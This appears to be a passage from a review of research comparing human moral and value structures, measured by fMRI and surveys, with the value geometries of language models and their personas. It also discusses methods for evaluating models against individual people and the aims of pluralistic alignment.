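The wrongness signature predicts how wrong a person thinks an act is, whatever the act. If one person is appalled by flag burning and another by tax evasion, it can give a high score to each person's response to the act they condemn. People can therefore share a neural code for wrongness and still disagree about which acts are wrong.

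People can also differ in the overall strength of the response. Suppose two people each rate four acts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the signature gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first person but 3, 4, 5 and 6 for the second. The correlation is 1 within each person but only 0.75 for all eight points together. Such a difference could explain why the signature did better within individuals than across them, though people's responses may differ in level for reasons unrelated to morality, such as the strength of their fMRI signal.

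The signature also reduces each pattern to one number, which leaves out most of the geometry. For example, a region might have two voxels, where the first tracks wrongness and the second tracks something else. In one person, betrayal and cheating both evoke (4, 0). In another, betrayal evokes (4, 0) and cheating evokes (4, 6). A signature based on the first voxel gives a score of 4 in every case, but the distance between betrayal and cheating is 0 for the first person and 6 for the second. Political orientation could affect that distance without changing the wrongness score.

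The signature worked better for some foundations than others. For each vignette, Hopp, Youk and colleagues averaged the signature's score over a group of participants and correlated it with the group's average wrongness rating:

| Vignettes | California, training group | California, second group | Duke | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Sanctity | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
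| Fairness | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Loyalty | 0.01 | −0.37 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Authority | 0.25 | −0.16 | 0.58 | −0.25 |

Sanctity was the only foundation with a statistically significant correlation in all four groups, while loyalty and authority had none in any group. Each foundation had few vignettes, so the individual figures are noisy. Averaging may also have hidden disagreement, since liberals and conservatives tend to differ over loyalty and authority.

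### Measuring one person's moral geometry

None of these studies measured a full value geometry for each person and checked that it was reliable. Van Baar and colleagues described each player by two numbers, and the wrongness signature produces one number per act. Wasserman and colleagues came closest, with a 60-by-60 matrix for each participant. But each person read every scenario only once, in about 33 minutes of scanning, which is too little data to show how much of any one matrix is noise.

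In *The Moral Foundations MRI Collection*, Hopp, Youk and colleagues (2026) released scans of 152 healthy adults from four studies, all of whom judged vignettes from the same standardized set. Anyone can use these scans to compute a separate matrix for each person, compare it with that person's ratings and test whether people with similar values also have similar geometries. Measuring how stable each person's geometry is would still require repeated scans.

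The samples are also narrow. Nearly all the participants lived in the United States, the Netherlands or Finland, and many were students. People of similar age and education probably have more similar moral views than the general population, so these studies may underestimate how much moral geometries vary. A signature that works for students in both California and Amsterdam might work less well for people whose moral upbringing was very different.

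## What have comparisons of language models with human value structure found?

Language models match human value structure closely in some studies and barely at all in others. One reason is that the studies vary a model's answers in different ways. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues ran each model repeatedly, whereas in *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera gave each model a series of personas. For the human data, Zheng and colleagues recruited 35 volunteers, while Yehudai and colleagues used correlations psychologists had already published.

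### Ranking 140 moral statements

Zheng and colleagues wrote 140 moral principles in English. Their 35 participants sorted these into nine columns by how much each was worth prioritizing. Every participant had to put eight principles in the top column, 28 in the middle and eight in the bottom, with set numbers in between, so nobody could rate everything highly.

The researchers correlated the participants' sorts with one another and used factor analysis to find people who sorted alike. They found three viewpoints, defined by 22, 8 and 5 people, and worked out an ideal sort for each. A statement's scores in these three sorts are its coordinates in the human geometry:

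| Statement | Viewpoint of 22 people | Viewpoint of 8 | Viewpoint of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should be free to choose their way of life | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| People should be free to choose partners, careers and beliefs | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| People should respect laws that protect public safety | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The two statements about freedom are 2 units apart, and the statement about laws is √(1² + 2² + 5²), or about 5.5, units from the first. This geometry keeps the minority viewpoints visible, unlike a plain average. It also gives five people as much weight as 22.

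The names of the viewpoints are a poor guide to their content. The researchers call the smallest viewpoint "Liberty & Accountability", but its bottom column includes the statements that governments should not tightly control information and that people should be held accountable when they benefit from unjust systems.

On the model's side, 12 models each ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperatures (a setting for how much randomness goes into a model's output), which gave 240 sorts. The researchers cut each ranking into the same nine columns. For each model and temperature, they then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main ways in which the statements' positions varied over the ten runs, and gave each statement three coordinates on that basis. They compared the two geometries by Procrustes alignment and by RSA. The results at temperature zero include the best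 scores on both measures:

| Model | Correlation between runs | Procrustes similarity | RSA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.546 | 0.277 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.237 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.794 | 0.174 | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.863 | 0.139 | −0.040 |
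| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.759 | 0.047 | −0.012 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.000 | None | None |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | None | None |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | None | None |

Each of the last three models varied too little between runs to yield a three-dimensional geometry. Gemini 3 Flash Preview yielded one at the higher temperature, but the two smaller Qwen models did not.

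These scores are low, but the study reports no chance level. Procrustes alignment uses the rotation that gives the best fit, so even two unrelated sets of 140 points in three dimensions would score roughly 0.1. Seven of the 19 Procrustes scores across both temperatures are below 0.14. The study also has no human benchmark, such as the score for a second group of people.

### Are the two geometries comparable?

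The human geometry records how three groups of people prioritize each statement, while the model geometry records how a statement's position changes when one model repeats the task. A model can therefore prioritize the statements much as people do and still score badly on how their positions change between repeats.

Suppose all three human viewpoints place one statement in the top column (+4) and another in the bottom column (−4). The distance between the two statements is √(3 × 8²), or about 13.9, the largest possible. Suppose a model also places them at +4 and −4 in every run. Standard PCA first subtracts each statement's average over the runs, which leaves zero for both statements, so the distance between them is zero even though the model agrees completely with all three viewpoints about them. If a model reproduced the majority's sort perfectly in all ten runs, the distance between every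 pair of statements would be zero.

The scores show signs of this problem. Across the 19 scored combinations of model and temperature, a model's consistency between runs correlates with its Procrustes similarity at about −0.82. The combinations are not independent, since most models appear twice, but the measure clearly gives higher scores to models that change their answers between runs.

GPT-5.1 has the highest Procrustes similarity, but it is also very sensitive to wording. Zheng and colleagues rephrased the prompt at temperature zero and averaged the model's rankings over three runs for each wording. The averages for different wordings correlated at only 0.099. Given how well single runs agree, the correlation should be about 0.73 if wording made no difference.

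The researchers also compared each model's average ranking with the closest of the three human viewpoints. This comparison is easier to interpret because both describe priorities. The median correlation was 0.143 and the highest was 0.332, so the models' priorities did not much resemble the participants' either.

A fairer test of structure would compare ten runs of a model with ten sorts by the same person, or compare 35 people with a varied set of simulated respondents.

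### How far do 35 people represent others?

Zheng and colleagues checked the human viewpoints by repeating the factor analysis with each participant left out in turn. The new viewpoints had average correlations of 0.997, 0.981 and 0.950 with the original ones. For the viewpoint defined by five people, the lowest correlation was 0.751.

This shows that no viewpoint depends mainly on one person, but every repetition still used 34 of the same 35 people. The researchers recruited them through personal networks, and 31 were between 18 and 34 years old. They lived in 22 countries, but people from different countries can still be similar in age, education and outlook. Leaving out one participant at a time can't reveal a viewpoint that nobody in the sample holds, such as one that older religious people might share.

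Even a random sample of 35 people would often miss a small group. If one person in 20 holds a viewpoint, there is a 47% chance that the sample includes at most one of them, which is too few to define a factor. Zheng and colleagues accept this limit and describe their result as a reference for one sample and one set of statements, not as universal morality.

The 140 statements also cover values unevenly, with 42 about justice and the welfare of all people and none about stimulation or humility. When the researchers scored regions of Schwartz's circle separately, the same model could match the human geometry in one region and show weak or negative agreement in another, a difference not visible in its overall score. But only six of Schwartz's 19 refined values had the eight statements required for a separate score. Eight statements give only 28 distances, so some of the differences between regions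 may be noise.

### Giving one model many personas

An earlier study, *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the source of variation matters. Six models answered Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire 300 times under each of several kinds of prompt. Some prompts gave no persona. In others, the model had to answer as someone with a certain name, someone of a certain age, gender, job and hobby, or someone who cares about a particular value, such as protecting the natural environment.

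For each kind of prompt, the researchers correlated the values across the 300 runs, drew a map from the correlations and compared it with the map for 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The table shows the mismatch between the maps at temperature zero for four of the models, where lower is better:

| Model | No persona | Name | Demographic details | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
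| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The same model can look very similar to people or very different from them, depending on what makes its answers vary. The models' average priorities depended less on the prompt. For many combinations of model and prompt, the ranking of the 19 values had a correlation above 0.8 with the human ranking.

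Rozen and colleagues also worked out why value prompts produce the circle. A model told to care about one value rates that value highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and the opposite values lowest. For most models, the scores followed a curve close to a sine wave.

This pattern alone can create the whole circle. Suppose a model prompted with value *k* gives value *j* a score of cos(*θⱼ* − *θₖ*), where *θ* is a value's angle on the circle. If the prompts are evenly spaced around the circle, each value's average score is 0, its variance is ½, and the covariance between values *i* and *j* is ½ cos(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*). Their correlation is therefore cos(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*). With ten values, neighbours correlate at 0.81 and opposites at −1.

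A single model can reproduce a population's value structure by applying one rule about which values go together. Applying the rule consistently shows that the model has learned how people's values tend to be related. But reproducing the structure doesn't by itself show that the simulated people differ from one another as real people do.

### What "Teaching Values to Machines" tested

*Teaching Values to Machines*, published in May 2026, extends this approach to Schwartz's ten basic values and to behaviour. Its seven models were Flan-T5-XXL, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 (8B and 70B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) and Qwen3-235B. Each prompt told the model to imagine being a person who greatly values something, such as power, and defined that value. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times.

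Each column in the data is a value, and each row is a participant in the human data or a run in the model data. The researchers correlated the values across the model's runs, drew a map from the correlations and aligned it with the human map. Their score is 1 minus the squared mismatch that remains after alignment, so 1 is a perfect match. Ten points placed at random would score about 0.17.

When all ten prompts had equal weight, the models averaged 0.79. The average rose to 0.83 when the researchers weighted the prompts by how common each dominant value is among people and used runs without a value prompt to represent people with no dominant value. Individual models then scored between 0.77 and 0.88. The 0.83 average is equivalent to a Procrustes correlation of about 0.91, close to the best results that Coelho and colleagues obtained when people judged how similar values are.

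The weights are debatable because the researchers assumed that 53% of people have no dominant value, citing the study by Witte and colleagues described earlier. The share in that study was only about 30% across all participants. The simulated population also has few people with unusual combinations of values, because each value prompt emphasizes a single value.

### Links between values and behaviour

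Yehudai and colleagues also tested whether values predicted behaviour in the simulated people as they do in humans. They correlated each value with each behaviour, then correlated the resulting table with the one from human studies.

| Behaviour measured | Human reference | Average agreement of the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping or giving away money in a game | 46 students in Israel | 0.78 |
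| Everyday behaviour | Adults and students in four countries | 0.73 |
| Personality traits | 246 students in Israel | 0.64 |
| Choice of charitable causes | 276 donors in Australia and 1,042 in the United States | 0.45 |
| Helping and sharing | 340 and 245 young adults in Italy | 0.39 |

The highest agreement is with the smallest human sample, which had 46 people. At that size, the margin of error for a correlation near zero is about ±0.29, so the human pattern is itself uncertain.

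Each human participant answered both questionnaires, so the correlations reflect how values and behaviour go together within a person. The model answered them in separate runs that shared only a prompt, such as an instruction to value power. Its correlations between values and behaviour therefore come almost entirely from differences between the prompts. They show that the model can reproduce how a power-seeking person tends to behave, but not whether two power-seeking people with slightly different values would also behave differently.

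The measure also doesn't account for the overall strength of the correlations. If three values correlate with giving at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in people and at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in a model, the measure shows perfect agreement, even though the values predict giving much more strongly in the model.

The significance tests make these results look more certain than they are. The researchers resampled the data 100 times and tested whether the average of the 100 correlations differed from zero. Resampling more times would make almost any nonzero average significant without adding any data.

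Most of the behaviour was also self-reported. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with how likely the models were to generate texts expressing the same traits, and the two did not match. Giving the models demographic personas changed their questionnaire answers in the expected direction, but the changes in generation probabilities did not follow human demographic patterns.

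### Are personas as varied as people?

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested whether personas can replace individuals. They described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using 31 attributes for each person: country, nine facts such as age and education, and 21 answers about personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions that the real respondents had also answered.

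The attributes explained 19% of the variance in the real people's answers. The rest came from other differences between people and from measurement error. In the models' answers, the variation explained by the same attributes equaled 62% of the human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models gave something close to a typical answer for each profile, although real people with the same profile differ a great deal.

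Running GPT-5-mini repeatedly with the same persona did not restore the missing differences. The variance between runs was 0.098 of the total human variance, only 12% of the 0.808 that the attributes left unexplained.

The correlation between the simulated answers and those of the matched person was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression trained on human answers using the same attributes reached 0.44, so the profiles contain information about people that the models did not use.

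The models' answers also had a simpler structure than people's. Suchecki and Florès measured this by the participation ratio, (Σ*λ*)²/Σ*λ*², where the *λ* are the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between questions. For two questions with a correlation of *r*, it equals 2/(1 + *r*²), which is 2 if the answers are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. For the 15 questions, it was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

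One likely cause is that the models rely on the same few values for many questions. Values accounted for 70% of what the attributes could predict about GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 37% for people's answers. For questions about personal responsibility for climate change, concern for nature alone accounted for 62% of what could be predicted in GPT-5-mini and 25% in people. Prompting models with values may therefore make the links between values and attitudes too strong, and a comparison of correlation patterns could miss this.

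Other studies find that simulated people vary too little. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that models used fewer effective response options than people on 75% to 99% of questions, depending on the dataset. In *Stable Personas* (2026), repeated conversations under identical conditions accounted for only about 7% of the variance in persona scores, and the choice of model for 0.3% to 2.6%. That consistency is useful for playing a character, but it means rerunning a persona adds little individual variation.

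### Different models as different respondents

Researchers can also treat each model as one respondent. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires on values, personality and other topics to 50 models (*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, 2026). A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models' questionnaire scores.

Models at one end of this dimension were more willing to attribute feelings and bodily sensations to themselves, while models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. The dimension doesn't correspond to a familiar human trait. Models from the same company could be far apart. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, while the highest score was 8.05. If two values correlate across models, this general way of answering may be the reason, rather than a connection between the values.

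Language models can still differ from one another along dimensions similar to those found in people. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a risk-taking factor correlated positively with self-direction (0.60) and stimulation (0.58), and negatively with security (−0.78) and conformity (−0.72). This pattern resembles Schwartz's axis from openness to conservation.

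### References built from theory or by models

Some studies compare models with a theory of human values instead of data from human participants. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares value directions inside a model with Schwartz's theoretical circle. Part of each direction was the same whether the model expressed the value by default or because a prompt told it to, and two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variance in these shared parts. The values were arranged much as the theory predicts, which is evidence that the model encodes the theory's distinctions, but not that it resembles any particular group of people.

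*Do LLMs Have Values?* starts from individual survey respondents, but it used language models to assign questions to the values they measure. For example, all five models assigned a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. A respondent who values friendship would therefore score higher on both. Such errors could make the human reference resemble the models' own representation of values.

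### Separate references for younger and older adults

Zhou (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment Deciphered*, built separate similarity matrices for younger and older adults, though for cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgment) rather than values. Zhou gave 72 everyday scenarios to 110 adults and three Chinese models (ERNIE 3.5, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1).

Biases in calculation were the most central in the younger adults' network of responses, while social biases were the most central in the older adults'. The average connection between types of bias was 0.107 for younger adults and 0.150 for older adults, compared with 0.036 to 0.097 for the models. Social biases were central in ERNIE and DeepSeek V3, as in the older group, but biases in belief were central in DeepSeek R1. Pooling the two age groups into one human reference would have hidden the difference between them.

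However, Zhou shows the matrices only as pictures and doesn't report how strongly each model's matrix correlates with that of each age group, so we can't tell by RSA which group a model resembles more. In the study, people also varied more (a standard deviation of 16.68) than the models did (4.95 to 9.78), but this again compares different people with repeated answers from one model.

### Training models on moral brain scans

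In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried to make language models more human-like by training them on fMRI brain scans from a 2013 study in which people judged accidental and intentional moral violations. They trained some models on these scans, some on a benchmark of written moral judgments called ETHICS, and some on both.

The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a generation of language models with between 108 million and 864 million parameters. To test them, the researchers used each model's internal activity to predict brain activity on scenarios held back from training, then correlated the predictions with the real activity:

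| Model | Score before training | Score after training on both |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 |

None of the training methods significantly improved the scores. The models predicted activity in brain regions involved in moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which the researchers included as a control. Adding brain data to the training did not consistently improve accuracy on ETHICS either.

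Karpov and colleagues suggest that researchers need more data on moral reasoning. Individual differences may be another obstacle, because a model that receives only the text of a scenario can't learn two people's different responses to it.

The result is also weak evidence about current models, which are much larger. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) tests newer models against brain scans of three people recorded at length, 49 people listening to *The Little Prince* and ten people reading short passages. These participants were following stories and other texts rather than judging right and wrong, so the study can't show whether brain data from moral judgments would help a newer model.

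## How can a model be tested against people who differ?

A model can match the people in a study more closely without capturing any of the differences between them. The clearest demonstration concerns photographs, not values. *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used data from eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI recordings. Each person had 45 minutes to arrange the same 100 photographs inside a circle, placing similar ones close together. The researchers also had an encoding model of each person's visual cortex, trained on responses to about 9,000 other photographs. They correlated the responses each model predicted for every pair of the 100 photographs, then compared the resulting geometry with that person's own judgments.

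They then made two versions of each encoding model. For the population version, they moved the model's geometry towards that of DreamSim, a model of how similar people in general find two images. For the personal version, they instead used a copy of DreamSim fitted to that person's judgments.

### Fitting a population and fitting a person

DreamSim describes each image *i* by a list of 1,792 numbers, *eᵢ*. To personalize it, Chong and colleagues multiplied each number by a weight for person *k*:

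similarity*ₖ*(*i*, *j*) = cos(*wₖ* ⊙ *eᵢ*, *wₖ* ⊙ *eⱼ*)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the cosine is 1 when the resulting lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the original DreamSim.

If DreamSim had only two features, redness and fruitiness, it might describe a red car as (1, 0), a red apple as (1, 1) and a green apple as (0, 1). The red apple would be equally similar to the car and to the green apple (0.71). For someone who pays more attention to colour, giving redness a weight of 2 would raise the red apple's similarity to the car to 0.89 and lower its similarity to the green apple to 0.45. As in INDSCAL, people share the same features and differ only in how much weight they give each one.

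Learning 1,792 weights from a few photographs can lead to overfitting, so the researchers penalized weights far from 1, learned the weights from 80 photographs at a time and tested them on the other 20. The personal copies of DreamSim had an average correlation of 0.314 with people's judgments, compared with 0.245 for the original, and the correlation rose for all eight people.

To adjust the encoding models, the researchers minimized

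10 × (mean squared change in predicted voxel responses) + 2 × (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the correlation between the encoding model's similarities and DreamSim's. The squared change keeps the predictions of brain activity close to the originals, while the correlation pulls the geometry towards the judgments.

They also used inter-subject RSA, with 28 pairs of people, to check whether people who judged the photographs similarly had similar encoding models. They then repeated the analysis with the measured fMRI responses in place of the judgments.

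| Encoding model | Match with the person's own judgments | Who resembles whom, by judgments | Who resembles whom, by measured fMRI | Change in accuracy for voxels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0.192 | −0.026 | 0.84 | None |
| Population version | 0.287 | −0.099 | 0.77 | −7.1% |
| Personal version | 0.377 | 0.508 | Not significant | −9.2% |

The population version improved the match for seven of the eight people, but people with similar judgments still didn't have similar models. This is unsurprising, because all the models had the same target. Any differences between them came from the brain recordings, and people with similar brain responses did not tend to make similar judgments (correlation −0.193, not significant). Charest and colleagues also found no such link for unfamiliar objects, and these photographs presumably had no personal meaning either.

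The personal version recovered much of the pattern in the judgments but lost the pattern in the measured fMRI. Some loss was unavoidable, because if two lists correlate at −0.193, no third list can correlate with both at more than √((1 − 0.193)/2), or about 0.64. Researchers who want to fit a model to individuals therefore have to specify whether they are fitting brain responses or judgments.

Eight people are too few to estimate such patterns precisely. Across ten ways of splitting the photographs, the correlation of 0.508 varied between 0.38 and 0.57. The result therefore doesn't depend on which photographs the researchers held out, but it could differ for eight other people. Chong and colleagues also don't report how consistent each person's judgments were, so readers can't tell whether someone who sorted by colour always does so or just happened to that day.

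Values may be harder to personalize this way because reweighting, like INDSCAL, can't capture differences in what people mean by "loyalty".

### Could a model pass as another person?

A researcher can test whether a model differs from people any more than people differ from each other, instead of fitting each individual. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose this standard for models of the brain in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of brains, then the distance between the model and each brain. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

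Feather and colleagues first correct the similarities for unreliability, so that noisy recordings don't make the test too easy. They also want researchers to report the similarity between brains alongside the noise ceiling from repeated recordings of the same person. The similarity between brains is usually lower, and studies often report it only in the supplement. On several common vision benchmarks, models already reach about 90% of the similarity between brains, so part of the apparent room for improvement is due to individual differences. In other areas, such as the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, the best models fall far short of that similarity.

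A model can pass this test even if it matches only one of the two ways of grouping freedom. In a sample of ten people like P, who groups freedom with security, and ten like Q, who groups it with loyalty, 90 of the 190 pairs agree perfectly and the other 100 correlate at only 0.2. A model with the same matrix as P agrees perfectly with ten people and correlates at 0.2 with the other ten. It passes because this mixture is almost the same as the one among the people themselves.

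A model equal to the average correlates at 0.775 with everyone in the group, though no two people in the group correlate at that value. Whether the model passes depends on the statistical test, and Feather and colleagues allow several. A rank-sum test checks whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. It would show little difference, because 0.775 is above 53% of the human correlations and below 47%. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distributions and would show that the model is unlike anyone in the group.

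P's matrix passes because it is a real person's matrix, but it misrepresents ten of the twenty people. Feather and colleagues mention a stricter standard for models meant to explain variation, which is that different instances of the model should vary as real animals do. They think this may matter most for higher cognition, where people often use different strategies. By that standard, a model of this group would need some instances like P and some like Q.

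Small samples also make the test easier to pass. With few people, the test may miss even a large difference, and a researcher could mistake the failure to find one for evidence that the model is human-like.

### Choosing how to match a model to a brain

Comparing activity patterns also requires a rule for translating one set of patterns into another. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) derive this rule from comparisons between animals. Their inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of mappings that predicts one subject's responses from another's as accurately as possible. One set of mappings is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other. For example, matching neurons one to one is stricter than linear regression because one-to-one matchings are only some of the possible linear maps.

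If predicting one mouse's neural responses from another's takes a linear map, it would be unfair to reject a model for needing one too. But if the model needs a more flexible map, it is less similar to a mouse than another mouse is.

Nobody can search through every possible set of mappings, so Thobani and colleagues compared a few familiar ones. A good mapping should predict the same brain area in another subject accurately, but it should also keep different areas apart. They measured this with the silhouette score,

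*s* = (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average dissimilarity between an area's responses and those of the same area in other subjects, and *b* is the average dissimilarity to other areas. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, the score is 0.75.

Soft matching, a relaxed form of one-to-one matching, gave the worst predictions in recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice that saw 118 visual stimuli 50 times each. Linear regression did much better, and a method that also accounted for how neurons convert input into firing did better still. In people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, ridge regression, a form of linear regression, worked best across seven visual areas. Accounting for this conversion didn't help, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show its effect.

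Soft matching was also worse at distinguishing areas in both species, even though it is the stricter method. Its predictions were often too poor to identify the same area in two subjects.

Two brains can each be used to predict the other, so Thobani and colleagues require the same of a model and a brain. For example, a model might have three units, two of which match a person's two voxels while the third tracks word length. The model would predict the voxels perfectly, but the voxels couldn't predict the third unit, so only the mapping from brain to model would reveal that the model encodes something extra.

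This mattered in practice when they compared image-recognition networks with the human visual cortex. The networks all predicted the brain's responses about equally well, but the brain's responses better predicted those networks that place units with similar responses near one another, as the visual cortex does.

Linear regression is risky for studying disagreement about values because it can hide a real difference in geometry, as it did for persons A and C. Requiring a map that works in both directions would not reveal the difference, because theirs does. Researchers should also compare distances, and they could test whether people who share a moral outlook can be matched with a stricter mapping than people who don't.

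### Comparing patterns of resemblance

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) applied the human standard to 47 vision models, using fMRI data from ten people who watched over 1,000 three-second videos. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region. With RSA, the models showed no sign of having reached the human level. Very different models also had nearly equal scores.

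To separate them, the researchers compared each region of one person's brain with every region of another's. Suppose one person's first visual area scores 0.9 against the same area in another brain, and 0.5 and 0.2 against two later areas. A model that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 against those three areas matches the human score for the first area, but its profile of scores correlates with the human one at only 0.08. The model predicts the first area well for reasons that have little to do with what distinguishes that area from the others.

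These profiles were very consistent between people, and they were more similar to each other than to any model's profile. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest scores overall, did poorly on this test in most regions. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful for predicting brain activity without working as the brain does.

People largely share these profiles, so the test is about what brains have in common. Chong and colleagues compared 28 pairs, applying the same idea to people instead of regions. Their approach would suit research on values better.

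Höfling and colleagues also calculated two human benchmarks, one predicting each person from another individual and the other predicting each person from the average of everyone else. The second is considerably higher because averaging reduces noise, and they suggest it may be a more meaningful target. That is reasonable if people share a geometry. But among the ten Ps and ten Qs, the benchmarks are 0.58 and 0.747 even though there is no noise, and the model equal to the group average scores higher than both.

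### When an average is enough

Averages are adequate for some purposes, such as ranking models when everyone's data give the same ranking. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that vision models that recognize images more accurately also resemble each other more and predict human brain activity better. They tested the links with brain activity separately for each person in the Natural Scenes Dataset, in a region that responds to pictures of bodies. The links were significant in all eight people, although the models predicted some people's activity better than others'.

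Chong and colleagues studied the same eight people. So the same models can fit everyone's brain data best even though the people differ in ways that a population model does not capture.

Yu and colleagues also linked brain alignment to local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a model's representations of similar images vary. This link was significant in all eight people too, but the paper describes it as negative in its main text and positive in its appendix, so the individual results need clarifying.

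Finding an effect in all eight participants is also weaker evidence about people in general than it sounds. If 31% of the population lacked the effect, a random sample of eight would still include no one without it about 5% of the time. That matters little for the basic workings of vision, which people probably share, but in a study of values, 31% would be a large minority to miss.

An average is also a sensible reference for studying what people share. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, studied how a storyteller's meaning reaches an audience. They recorded the brain activity of one storyteller and 22 listeners using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Twenty other people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten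 dimensions, including space, animacy (how alive something is), emotion and social content. The researchers then used the ratings to predict the listeners' brain activity from the storyteller's.

The models' ratings worked about as well as the average human ratings. Larger models also organized the dimensions more as people did, which gives some support to the idea that models converge on what people share. But the models' geometries differed from people's despite the similar overall scores. The differences were largest on animacy, emotion and social content, and the larger models' ratings were not reliably closer to people's for emotion or animacy. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. If they haven't, convergence may be weakest for the kind of meaning that values depend on.

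A model that has learned what most people share could still fit some people badly. In *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing*, Karas, Chang and colleagues (2026) used six language models to predict the brain activity of 23 students who wrote code and prose in a scanner. The models predicted brain activity poorly for some students who had done well on the coding task. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning makes models give nearly the same answer every time, which could make them a poor match for people with different strategies.

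They did not test this explanation, and their method counts against it. They based the predictions on the models' internal representations of what each student typed, not on answers the models wrote, and fitted a separate mapping for each student. How the students typed in the scanner may explain more. The students could not see the keyboard, and predictions were worse for those who deleted more of what they typed (*r* = −0.525).

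Karas and colleagues also describe a possible personal "fingerprint". For code, the brain regions that their best model predicted most accurately overlapped by 66% between the model's layers for the same student, but by only 39% between students. The comparison isn't quite fair, because all the layers were tested on the same recording and so share its noise. For another model, CodeGemma 7B, the two figures were nearly equal, at 38% and 39%. Scanning the students again would show whether the fingerprint lasts.

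The persona studies, such as the one by Suchecki and Florès, provide better evidence that models are too uniform.

### Which people should a model match?

Better tests still leave open what a model should match. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review work on pluralistic alignment, which treats disagreement between people as something a model should represent. They distinguish three aims:

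- Overton pluralism: presenting the range of views that people hold on a question
- Steerable pluralism: faithfully adopting a particular perspective when asked
- Distributional pluralism: giving answers in the same proportions as a population does

Researchers also have to specify the population, which could be a whole sample, a country or a subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a separate aim, because predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a model represents disagreement among many people. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 specified both an aim and a human reference clearly enough to classify. None of the 29 tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup.

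Distributional alignment requires a model's probabilities to match the human ones for a question *x*, an answer *y* and a group *g*: *P*(model)(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*(human)(*y* | *x*, *g*). Opinion surveys are the main way to measure the human side, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers measure how far models are from such a distribution, but few try to train a model to match one. One earlier method combined models of different communities according to each community's share of the population, which works only if each model represents its community well. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs* instead uses measured human values for every question.

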